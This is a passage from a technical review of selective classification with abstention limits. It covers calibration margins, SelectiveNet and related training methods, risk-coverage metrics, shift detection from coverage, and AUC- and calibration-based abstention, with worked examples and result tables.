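The theoretical slack is a_m = √(72 log(4m)/m), with a natural logarithm. With m = 1,000 unlabelled inputs, it is about 0.77. Subtracting 77 percentage points from a 20% limit gives a negative number, so the classifier could never abstain. The slack falls below 20 points only after about 20,000 inputs and reaches 5 points at about 412,000.

Most of this comes from the proof technique. The slack has to bound the largest gap between the distribution of scores in the sample and in the population, and Shekhar and colleagues use a general inequality that applies to much more complicated problems. Denis and Hebiri's proof relies on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which is specific to this gap and bounds the probability that it exceeds t by 2exp(−2mt²). At m = 1,000, the slack is 0.043 with 95% confidence. With 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to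 the failure probability of 1/m in the theorem, it is 0.062, less than a tenth of 0.77.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound holds for all cutoffs at once, so a team can compare several limits on the same sample. For a single limit, an exact binomial calculation allows a smaller margin. If a cutoff's true abstention rate is 20%, the number of abstentions in a sample of 1,000 has a binomial distribution with mean 200, and the probability of 178 or fewer is below 5%. Setting the cutoff to abstain on only 178 of the sample inputs therefore keeps the true rate at or below 20% with at least 95% confidence, provided there are no ties.

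*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses this kind of calculation in a method for guaranteeing coverage. The method finds the cutoff by binary search and divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. With 1,000 inputs the search takes ten steps, and dividing the probability among them lowers the target from 178 abstentions to about 167. If no scores tie, this correction is unnecessary, because the sample size alone determines which rank gives the required confidence.

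The table applies these margins to the four-group example, with 1,000 unlabelled inputs, a 20% limit and a system that breaks ties at random.

| Method | Target rate in the sample | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% | Joint error at the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 20.0% | About one half | 6.3% |
| Exact binomial, 95% | 17.8% | At most 5% | 6.9% |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz, 95% | 15.7% | At most 5% | 7.4% |
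| Slack of Shekhar and colleagues | Never abstains | 0% | 13.3% |

The exact margin raises joint error by about half a percentage point, because the model answers some cases from group C that reviewers could have taken. More unlabelled data, which is usually cheap, makes this increase smaller.

### Searching over prices

The cube-based estimator becomes impractical with many features, since ten features with ten intervals each already give ten billion cubes. Shekhar and colleagues propose a second method that reuses learning algorithms designed for a fixed penalty per abstention. These algorithms minimise a convex loss, which makes training tractable. However, the loss includes the penalty, and under a rate limit nobody knows the right penalty in advance.

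The method finds it by binary search:

1. Start with a price range from 0 to 0.5 and take the midpoint.
2. Train a classifier with this price on the labelled data.
3. Measure how often it abstains on the unlabelled data, and add a slack.
4. Stop if the result falls in a narrow window just below the limit. If the classifier abstains too often, raise the price, and if it abstains too rarely, lower it.
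5. Repeat with the midpoint of the remaining range.

Ten rounds narrow the deferral penalty to a range of about 0.0005 but require training ten classifiers. The method's guarantee assumes that the learner can represent the optimal classifier at every penalty, a strong condition for real data.

The search also fails if no abstention penalty gives a rate in the window. In the four-group example, the rate drops from 30% to 10% as the penalty passes 0.25, so the search converges to 0.25 without reaching a rate near 20%. The theorem assumes that the abstention rate doesn't jump at the cutoff, which rules out this case.

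In experiments on standard datasets, with limits from 10% to 60%, the search found classifiers whose abstention rates were very close to the limit. But the experiments used a slack of only 0.1/√m instead of the theoretical one. At m = 1,000 that is 0.3 percentage points, a quarter of the standard deviation of the measured rate at a 20% limit. If a team set a cutoff on a fixed set of scores with this margin, the true rate would still exceed the limit about 40% of the time. The experiments show that the search can reach a target abstention rate, but they give little evidence about the high-probability guarantee.

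Shekhar and colleagues compared this with a method that trains once, with the limit as a constraint. To keep the problem convex, the method replaces the count of abstentions with a hinge loss, which is never smaller than the count and is also positive for inputs the model only narrowly answers. The resulting classifiers abstained much less than the limit allowed, so in the experiments the authors had to multiply the limit by a factor of up to two, chosen by trial.

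### What it means to keep to the limit

A system can "respect a 20% limit" in three senses. The plain quantile guarantees the limit on average over possible calibration samples, the safety margin guarantees it for the long-run rate of one particular system, and a daily quota guarantees it for every day's caseload.

Suppose a team sets the cutoff with 100 unlabelled inputs and the scores have no ties. A new input is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking, and under Denis and Hebiri's rule the model abstains if the input is among the 20 riskiest. The abstention rate, averaged over calibration samples, is 20/101, or 19.8%. So the limit holds on average even with a small sample and no safety margin.

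A hospital usually calibrates once and then keeps its cutoff, though. The true rate varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, and it exceeds 20% in 46% of them. A hospital that got a rate of 24% would send its reviewers 20 extra cases out of 500 every day. A safety margin makes it unlikely that the long-run rate of the system in use is above the limit.

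The number of abstentions varies from day to day even with a perfect cutoff, and a larger calibration sample does not reduce this variation. If 500 independent cases arrive each day and the true abstention rate is exactly 20%, the daily number has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 9. Staff who can review exactly 100 cases a day would have too many on nearly half of all days. To keep overloads to about one day in twenty, the hospital could staff for 115 cases or lower the target rate to about 17%.

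A per-batch quota meets the limit exactly, whatever the distribution of cases, and needs no calibration sample. With a limit of 20% and a batch of 500 cases, the system waits for all 500, ranks them by estimated risk, and hands over the top 100. However, nobody gets an answer until the batch is complete, and how each case is handled depends on the others in the batch. The same scan might go to a reviewer one day and receive an automatic answer on another day when many of the other scans are riskier.

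A quota can also increase errors, because it fixes the number of cases handed over whether the batch is easy or hard. In the four-group example, the effect is negligible with 500 cases. The reviewers almost always take all of group D and part of C, as they would under the optimal population rule. If the quota is 2 out of every 10 cases, some batches contain three cases from D and others contain none, and expected joint error rises from 6.3% to 6.7%.

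### Guaranteeing the risk instead

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method enforces a ceiling on selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, which a guarantee on the abstention rate does not limit. It ranks labelled examples by the model's confidence and uses binary search to look for a cutoff. At each step, it counts the errors among the answered examples and uses an exact binomial bound to compute the highest true error rate consistent with that count. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' coverage method has the same structure but counts answers instead of errors, so it needs no labels.

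On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the correct class would be among the model's five best guesses in at least 98% of answered cases. Under this guarantee, the model answered almost 60% of the images and handed over the rest.

A team can still learn about both quantities by setting the cutoff from unlabelled data and checking the risk at that cutoff with labelled data. If the model is wrong on 79 of 1,000 labelled cases that it answers, the selective risk is at most about 9.5% with 95% confidence. If that is too high, the team has to improve the model or find more reviewers. Unless the scores rank risk badly, no other cutoff on the same scores will satisfy both requirements with the same evidence.

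### When the inputs change

All these ways of controlling the rate, except the per-batch quota, assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. If the mix of cases changes, a fixed cutoff no longer corresponds to the same quantile. When the clinic in the earlier example received more patients from group D, the old cutoff sent 40% of cases to reviewers, although the limit was 20%. A safety margin of two to four percentage points is too small for a change of that size.

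The clinic can easily restore the rate by recomputing the quantile from recent unlabelled cases. This brings the workload back to 20%, but joint error in that example still rises to 12.9%.

The abstention rate can serve as an alarm. With 500 cases a day and a true abstention rate of 20%, an alarm that goes off above 127 abstentions would do so by chance on fewer than one day in 500. If the true rate rose to 40%, there would be about 200 abstentions a day, and the alarm would go off on the first day. If it rose only to 25%, the alarm would go off on about 40% of days, so the rise would probably take two or three days to notice.

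Bar-Shalom and colleagues develop this idea into a general test for changes in the inputs. They choose cutoffs with target coverages spread between 10% and 100% and calculate a guaranteed lower bound on coverage for each. For each new window of inputs, they measure how far the coverage at each cutoff falls below its bound, average the shortfalls, and test whether the average is significantly above zero. The test uses only unlabelled data.

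In one example, they calibrated a network on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then gave it 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, which belong to none of the network's classes. The bound still held at the cutoff for 90% coverage, but it was violated at lower coverages, with the largest violations near 40%. A system with a 10% limit that tracked only its own abstention rate would have missed the change, even though none of its answers could be right. Monitoring several cutoffs is therefore worthwhile even if only one is in use.

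The coverage method worked well with small windows across several kinds of change, including noise, rotation and adversarial alterations. With 50 images per window, it had a better than 90% chance of ranking a changed window as more suspicious than an unchanged one, for all three networks tested. On one of the networks, the best competing method did not reach 90% even with 100 images. The competing method also had to process the whole calibration set for every test, which took 95 seconds with a simulated set of a million images. The coverage method took less than a thousandth of a second.

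This approach can miss two kinds of change. It counts only falls in coverage, so unfamiliar inputs on which the model is confidently wrong may go unnoticed. And if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, for instance because a disease becomes harder to recognise from the same scan, the scores don't change either. The system then keeps to its limit while making more errors, and detecting the increase requires new labels.

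### Average workload in fraud review

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, reports how much workload can vary when a system controls risk but not the fraction of cases handed over. A model scores financial transactions for fraud, and the system may automatically approve those with low scores or block those with high scores. It does so only where recent random audits show, with high confidence, that the error rate is below a set ceiling. People review all other transactions and the audited ones.

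Deng ran this system on past data from three sources, using days as the periods for online payments, hours for card transactions, and longer time steps for Bitcoin transactions.

| | Online payments | Card transactions | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share reviewed | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Median | 23.2% | 34.6% | 40.4% |
| 95th percentile | 32.4% | 100% | 54.8% |
| 99th percentile | 38.0% | 100% | 65.4% |
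| Periods above 30% | 8.8% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Periods above 50% | 0% | 40.8% | 10.8% |

If reviewers can take half of all transactions, the mean workload fits their capacity in all three cases. But the card reviewers would have too much work in two hours out of five, and in the worst hours they would have to review every transaction.

Chance variation in the number of cases explains very little of this. The card data has nearly 6,000 transactions an hour, so random variation around a constant rate of 46% would have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The main cause is that, on average, the system did not have enough audit results to automate anything until about the seventh of the 24 hours, so people reviewed every transaction until then. A longer trial would reduce the effect of these hours on the average, but staff would still have to review every transaction during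 them.

The audits also take reviewing time. For online payments, auditing 5% of transactions led to a total workload of 27.0%, because the system had too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits took more time than the extra automation saved. A team that only has to control the abstention rate can skip the audits and recalibrate without labels, but it then has no current evidence about the error rate of the automatic decisions.

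## Training for one coverage or for every coverage

A cutoff can keep any trained classifier within a limit on handovers, but the classifier might do better if its training accounted for the limit. A clinic that can hand over at most 10% of its scans could train a network to do well on the 90% it will answer, or train one network on all scans and move the cutoff whenever staffing changes.

### Where specialised training could help

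A network that reproduced the true class probabilities would gain nothing from being trained for one coverage, because the same labels and the same ranking of cases are best under every limit. Real networks have limited capacity and data, so training reduces some errors at the expense of others. Ordinary training counts errors on all inputs equally, including inputs the model will later hand over.

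Suppose the network in the four-group example can either cut the error rate in D from 45% to 25% or cut the rate in B from 10% to 5%, but not both.

| Improvement | Joint error, no abstention | Joint error, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| D | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| B | 11.8% | 7.3% |

Ordinary training would improve accuracy on D, because this avoids more errors over all inputs. Under a 10% limit, that improvement doesn't help, since reviewers could already take all of D. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) makes the same argument with an exam in which students answer five of ten questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten.

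Training for one coverage has drawbacks, though. Each new limit requires a new network. The network can still learn useful features from the inputs it will hand over, and nobody knows before training which inputs those will be, so it has to learn which inputs to answer while it is learning how to answer them.

### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet is a network trained for one target coverage c. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as the first work to approach selective classification by changing a network's architecture. A shared body turns each input into features, which feed three output layers, or heads. The prediction head f predicts the class. The selection head g outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if this number is high enough. The auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but is used only during training.

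On m training examples, the empirical coverage and selective risk are

φ̂ = (1/m) Σ g(xᵢ)

R̂ = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / φ̂

and the full loss is

L = α · [R̂ + λ · max(0, c − φ̂)²] + (1 − α) · (1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For classification, ℓ is the cross-entropy, a surrogate loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

Dividing by φ̂ stops the network from reducing its loss by lowering g everywhere. If every g(xᵢ) halves, the numerator and denominator both halve, and R̂ stays the same. Only the relative values of g affect R̂, so g weights the training of f toward inputs with high g.

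The squared term is zero when coverage is at or above the target. Below the target, further abstention increases the penalty at a rate of 2λ(c − φ̂) per unit of coverage lost. With λ = 32, this rate rises by 0.64 for each percentage point of shortfall, so a small shortfall is enough to discourage further abstention.

The auxiliary loss weights all examples equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider it essential because without it the network would focus on a fraction c of the training set before learning good features, and would overfit to the wrong examples.

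Even so, the trained network misses its target coverage on new inputs. Using the rule of answering when g(x) > 0.5, the network trained for 70% coverage of CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images. The one trained for 95% answered 91%, so it handed over 9% of the images when only 5% was permitted. An ordinary network missed by more when Geifman and El-Yaniv set its cutoff on the training images, answering only 76% with a 90% target. They therefore reset the cutoff on g after training, using separate unlabelled images.

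After resetting the cutoffs, they compared SelectiveNet with an ordinary network of the same basic design, which used its highest class probability as its confidence score. This is called the softmax score, after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. At 90% coverage of CIFAR-10, selective risk was 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for the ordinary network, or about 41 fewer errors in 9,000 answers for SelectiveNet. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet nearly halved the risk, from 0.68% to 0.35%. On a set of house-number images at 95% coverage, the two networks' risks were indistinguishable.

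### How much the target coverage matters

SelectiveNet beat an ordinary network in these results, but they don't show whether specialising in one coverage was the reason. A further experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv helps to show whether it was. They took networks, each trained for one of five coverages, and reset each network's cutoff to test it at all five. The table gives selective risk on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the ordinary network in the last row.

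| Trained for | Used at 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.43 |
| All inputs (softmax score) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 2.89 |

The SelectiveNet trained for the coverage in use had the lowest risk at only one of the coverages tested, 75%. Many of the differences are within the noise, and Geifman and El-Yaniv conclude that the matching network is close to the best at every coverage tested. But the other SelectiveNets are usually close too. At 85% coverage, all five have a risk between 1.35% and 1.48%, compared with 1.78% for the ordinary network. Most of the gain must come from something they share, such as the extra heads or the combined loss.

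A plot of the learned features fits the specialisation argument better. SelectiveNet, trained for 70% coverage, separated the classes poorly among the images it abstained on, whereas the ordinary network kept them fairly distinct. SelectiveNet may have used less capacity on those images, but the plot can't show whether this helped it classify the images it answered.

Feng and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, that a selection head is not the best way to judge a network's answers. They got lower selective risk by ignoring the head's output and ranking inputs by the classifier's own softmax score, according to *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024).

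Wu and colleagues tested this on two methods that give the network an extra "abstain" class. Deep Gamblers treats the class probabilities as bets and maximises the average of log(s_y + s_abstain/o), where s_y is the probability placed on the true class and o is a fixed payoff. Probability placed on abstaining therefore earns a smaller but certain return. Self-adaptive training gradually mixes the network's predictions into the labels, and moves probability to the extra class on examples where the predictions and labels disagree. The table shows selective risk on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

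| Training | Ranking by | 90% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gamblers | Abstain class | 21.84% | 12.81% |
| Deep Gamblers | Softmax score | 21.72% | 12.05% |
| Self-adaptive | Abstain class | 21.68% | 12.11% |
| Self-adaptive | Softmax score | 21.59% | 11.83% |
| Ordinary | Softmax score | 21.86% | 12.28% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | Softmax score | 20.97% | 11.23% |

The softmax score ranked inputs better than the abstain class for both methods, though by very little at 90% coverage. With Deep Gamblers, however, the abstain class did slightly better on CIFAR-10, and it also did better on a set of celebrity portraits at coverages of 40% and below.

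Feng and colleagues reported a larger gap on ImageNet. At 90% coverage, self-adaptive training had a selective risk of 22.67% with its abstain class, while their improved version had 21.57%. However, the improved version also added a training term that rewards confident predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking.

Wu and colleagues' method trains the features and leaves the output layer alone. It pulls together the features of images that the network correctly assigns to a class, and pushes away those of images it wrongly assigns to the same class. One network then serves all coverages. On ImageNet at 90% coverage, the method reduced selective risk to 20.68%, but the network was also more accurate overall. When they stopped training early, so that its error on all images roughly matched that of Feng and colleagues' version, its risk at 90% coverage was 21.71%,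 and it remained ahead only at coverages from 20% to 80%. For a user who can hand over at most 10% of cases, the benefit therefore came from the network's better overall accuracy.

### One-sided prediction

Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, build abstention into training without a selection head. For each class k, they look for the largest set of inputs S_k that the system can label k with few mistakes:

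maximise P(X ∈ S_k) subject to P(X ∈ S_k, Y ≠ k) ≤ ε_k

The system abstains on inputs that belong to none of the sets. Strictly, the sets must not overlap, but this requirement makes the joint problem hard, so the method drops it. An input in two sets is a mistake for at least one of them, so low error limits keep the overlap small. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the coverage lost this way is at most twice the total permitted error. In practice, a single network has one output per class, training reweights the classes' losses against each other, and the system uses a common cutoff to decide which inputs to answer.

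The method is designed for a ceiling on joint error, but Gangrade and colleagues also compared selective risk at fixed coverage. The results at 90% were:

| Dataset | One-sided prediction | Softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.67% | 6.52% | 6.45% | 6.14% |
| House numbers | 1.01% | 1.04% | 1.31% | 1.06% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.74% | 2.28% | 3.30% | 2.50% |

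In tests by Gangrade and colleagues, SelectiveNet barely beat the softmax score on CIFAR-10 and did worse on the other two datasets, even though they tried 40 values of its target coverage. They used a different network design from the original experiments, so SelectiveNet's larger lead in those experiments may have depended on the design.

The large lead of one-sided prediction on CIFAR-10 should be treated with some caution, because the softmax baseline was unusually weak there. The reported risks imply that the baseline network would have been wrong on about 26% of the first twentieth of images it abstained on, and on about 51% of the next twentieth. With a good ranking, the first group would have the higher error rate. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, the first twentieth had an error rate of about 49%.

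Gangrade and colleagues could choose from 30 candidate networks, trained with different settings, for each of 20 error targets on CIFAR-10. They chose the same network every time and changed only the cutoff. On the house numbers, the choice of network varied with the target.

### Training a score for every coverage

If one score has to serve every limit, its training should reward a good ranking at every coverage. The usual summary of this is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Sort n labelled examples from most to least confident, and let L(i) be the total loss on the first i. The area is

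AuRC = (1/n) Σ L(i)/i

Each term L(i)/i is the selective risk when the model answers only the i examples it is most confident about, which is a coverage of i/n. The sum weights all coverages equally, so the area is the expected selective risk for a target coverage drawn uniformly at random, as Franc and colleagues point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

The area is hard to optimise directly because it depends on the sorted order. Franc and colleagues replace it with the SELE loss, short for "selective classifier learning". For a fixed classifier with loss ℓᵢ on example i, and an uncertainty score s, it is

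SELE = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ · 1{s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xⱼ)}

Each error counts once for every example with an equal or higher uncertainty score, so errors with lower uncertainty scores add more to the SELE loss. If no scores tie, the SELE loss equals the average of L(i)/n, which is the joint error averaged over all coverages. For training, the smooth function log(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ))) replaces the yes-or-no comparison of scores.

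With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the score, minimising either version gives a proper score, one that ranks inputs by conditional risk. Franc and colleagues prove the same for a simpler method, loss regression, which minimises the average of (ℓᵢ − s(xᵢ))². Its ideal solution is the conditional risk. Neither method needs a target coverage, so the same score can be used for every limit.

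The SELE loss is never larger than the area. The 2021 preprint states that the area is at most twice the SELE loss for any score, but this is false for some bad rankings. If there are four examples and the only error is on the most confident one, the area is 0.52, which is more than twice the SELE loss of 0.25. The bound holds whenever selective risk never falls as coverage rises.

### What the average hides

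The area under the risk-coverage curve averages selective risk over all coverages. Nine tenths of those coverages are below 90%, where a clinic that can hand over at most 10% of cases will never operate. The area also gives the most weight to errors among the most confident answers, because they raise selective risk at almost every coverage. With many examples, an error a fraction u of the way down the confidence ranking has a weight of about ln(1/u), which is 2.3 at the 10% mark and 0.1 at the 90% mark. The SELE loss weights these errors less unevenly, at 0.9 and 0.1.

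A score with a better area can therefore be worse for a particular user. In the four-group example, suppose one score doesn't separate A from B, and another puts C and D in the wrong order.

| Score | Area | Selective risk, 20% limit | Selective risk, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 4.7% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| Confuses A and B | 6.5% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| Reverses C and D | 5.2% | 10.4% | 12.0% |

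The score that confuses A and B has the worst area, but it does as well as the correct order under either limit because the model answers both groups. The score with the second-best area ranks cases wrongly at the point where the limit applies. A user with one fixed limit should compare methods by their risk at that coverage.

### A comparison of 18 methods

Pugnana and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. The methods included SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training, SELE, loss regression, the softmax score and ensembles. Some combined selective training with ranking by the softmax score, as Feng and colleagues had proposed. One-sided prediction was not included because its code was not fully public.

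For each method, they divided its error rate on the answered inputs by the error rate of always naming the most common class, so lower values are better. The table shows the two best and two worst methods for two-class problems and for problems with more classes.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% | More classes, 99% | More classes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average softmax score | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
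| One network, softmax score | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | – | – | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Loss regression | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |

The ensemble had the best average rank at every coverage, but its lead over many of the other methods wasn't statistically significant. Depending on the coverage and type of problem, the leading group contained between 8 and 14 methods. With two classes, the ensemble barely improved on a single network, and it takes about ten times as long to train because it needs ten networks.

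SELE and loss regression did badly despite their theoretical guarantees. Both methods trained the classifier on half the training data and used the other half to learn the score. At 99% coverage a method can gain little by choosing which inputs to answer, so most of the gap between SELE's relative error of 0.252 and the ordinary network's 0.197 probably reflects a weaker classifier. Loss regression's relative error didn't improve between 99% and 70% coverage, so it also ranked inputs poorly.

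SelectiveNet did significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one of Pugnana and colleagues' tests. The variant that kept SelectiveNet's training but ranked inputs by the softmax score was never significantly worse, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SelectiveNet, because Pugnana and colleagues tuned its settings at only three of the seven coverages. They also used one split of each dataset and measured variation by resampling the test data, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs.

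The choice of training method matters little for keeping to the limit, because all the methods set their cutoffs after training and most came close to the target coverage. With no tolerance, methods met the target in about 40% to 57% of tests on two-class problems, as expected when the cutoff is a plain quantile. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the best method on two-class problems met the target in almost 98% of tests, and four methods always met it on problems with more than two classes.

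On this evidence, a developer with a fixed limit should usually focus on training one accurate classifier and rank inputs by its own scores. Training a separate network for the limit might still help if the network is small for the task, as in the example with groups B and D, but none of these experiments shows a reliable gain from it. Later results have not confirmed SelectiveNet's 2019 lead, and the softmax score remains a strong baseline, at least for new inputs that resemble the training data.

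### Scores for changed inputs

Pugnana and colleagues also gave the image classifiers pictures of random noise, which an ideal system would never answer. No method abstained on all the noise for every dataset. The best was an ensemble that ranked inputs by the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It answered 46% of the noise images when its cutoff was set for 99% coverage of normal images, and 15% when it was set for 70%. The ensemble that averaged softmax scores, which performed best overall on normal data, answered 70% and 22% at the same two settings.

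Noise is an extreme case. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, a paper presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, study a milder one called covariate shift, where the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats may have to recognise drawings of them. Their starting point is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from which they conclude that the best confidence score is the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Here p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. If E is the overall error rate, Bayes' rule gives

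p_c(x)/p_w(x) = [(1 − r(x))/r(x)] · [E/(1 − E)]

The ratio falls as the conditional risk r(x) rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. Heng and Soh estimate it in a new way, by comparing an input's features with those of training examples that the classifier got right and wrong. One score uses the distances to the nearest examples of each kind, and the other uses the distances to normal distributions fitted to each kind. They then add a score from earlier work, the logit gap, which is the difference between the network's two highest raw outputs.

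They tested two large image networks, CLIP and EVA, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, both alone and mixed with altered or unusual images such as sketches. They also tested a smaller language model on classifying Amazon reviews. The table gives the average area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100.

| Score | CLIP, seven image tests | EVA, four image tests | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
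| Softmax score | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Best combination with a likelihood-ratio score | 5.01 | 3.86 | 13.6 |

On images, the logit gap, which needs no stored training examples, accounted for about four fifths of the improvement over the softmax score. The softmax score is therefore no longer the obvious default for large pretrained image networks. On reviews, the logit gap did slightly worse than the softmax score, and the best combination did only slightly better.

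The choice of network mattered more than the last refinement of the score. On the four tests used for both networks, the best area was 3.86 for EVA and 6.43 for CLIP. The paper's text compares 3.86 with 5.01, but 5.01 is CLIP's average over all seven tests.

These results are areas under curves, so they don't directly give the risk when at most 10% of cases can be handed over. Heng and Soh also plot the full curves for selected datasets, and on those their scores do best at all coverages.

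### Language models

Training a separate large language model for each limit would take an especially large amount of compute, and the natural alternative is to set a cutoff on one score. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) use such a cutoff in *Knowing When Not to Answer* to decide when a system should answer scientific questions. They tested six language models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

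In their system, the language model breaks each claim into simple conditions. A separate, smaller model then estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and fixed rules turn these estimates into an answer. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the conditions critical to the claim.

Accuracy differed only modestly between the six models, but abstaining on low-confidence answers substantially reduced selective risk at moderate coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that knowing when the evidence is sufficient matters more than picking the best model. Their design partly explains this result, because the same smaller model judges the evidence in every case.

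The score can also rank answers badly. If the system finds strong evidence for one critical condition of a claim and none for another, it answers that there is not enough information, but its confidence is high because of the first condition. A cutoff on this score would let the answer through even if the system had failed to recognise evidence for the second condition.

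## Goals that a single confidence ranking cannot serve

Abstaining on the riskiest inputs relies on two assumptions. The first is that the total loss is a sum of separate losses, one per input, so abstaining on one input removes the same loss whatever happens to the others. The second is that every abstention uses the same amount of the limit, so any two inputs can be swapped. Both assumptions hold for the error rate of a classifier that labels one input at a time. Some goals violate one of them, and others satisfy both but depend on something the model's confidence doesn't measure, such as accuracy for a particular group of people.

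### Ranking quality

Lenders often use a credit model to rank applicants, and judge it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repays. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, maximise the AUC on the cases the model keeps, subject to a minimum coverage. Because the AUC compares pairs of applicants, the value of keeping one depends on which others the model keeps.

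Suppose a model sorts 1,000 loans into three bands with accurate default probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%. In the last two columns, ties count as half.

| Band | Loans | Defaults | Repaid loans that a defaulter here outranks | Defaulters who outrank a repaid loan here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 97% | 29% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 80% | 76% |
| Low | 600 | 6 | 32% | 97% |

The AUC is 0.866, which is the average of the fourth column over all defaulters and also the average of the fifth over all repaid loans. Removing a loan with a figure below 0.866 therefore raises the AUC. In the middle band both figures are below 0.866, so abstaining raises the AUC whether or not the customer would default. In the high band it does so only if the customer would repay, and in the low band only if the customer would default.

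The least confident predictions are in the high band, where the chance of default is about 50%. If the model can abstain on at most 10% of cases, abstaining on these is best for accuracy but bad for the ranking.

| Model abstains on | AUC | Error rate if it predicts repayment for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.866 | 8.6% |
| High band | 0.760 | 4.0% |
| A third of the middle band | 0.885 | 8.4% |

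Pugnana and Ruggieri prove a general version of this argument. They derive a band of scores in which removing any case raises the AUC, whatever its true class. A case is in the band if the share of positives scoring at least as high is no more than a value slightly below the AUC, and the share of all cases scoring at least as low is no more than the AUC times the fraction of negatives. The band's width does not depend on the limit on abstentions, so their algorithm, AUCROSS, abstains on a window around the middle of the band that contains the permitted fraction of cases. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, study the corresponding interval for accuracy and find that, under a symmetry condition, it is centred on the score at which both classes are equally likely.

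In tests on nine datasets, the difference was largest where positives were rare. On one credit dataset, 6.7% of borrowers got into financial distress. When the standard method lowered its target coverage from 99% to 75% by dropping the least confident cases, its AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.738. With AUCROSS, the AUC rose from 0.868 to 0.904. On a balanced set of cat and dog photographs, the standard method's AUC barely changed.

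The position of the band seems to explain most of this gain. AUCROSS uses cross-fitting, which scores each training example with a model trained on other examples, but a simpler variant without it also reached 0.904 on the credit data. On a task of finding cats among other images, AUCROSS answered 94.5% of cases when its target was 75%, so it used less than a quarter of its permitted abstentions. The simpler variant answered 74.9% and had a higher AUC, 0.921 against 0.870.

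### Reliable probabilities

A doctor may need a probability more than a label. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably correct, but the 30% could change the patient's care. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, therefore select inputs on which the model's stated probabilities are reliable. If f(x) is the stated probability of cancer and g(x) = 1 means that the model answers, the goal is

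P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a, g(X) = 1) = a for every stated probability a

This is usually out of reach for a fixed model, so they minimise the deviation from it subject to a floor on coverage.

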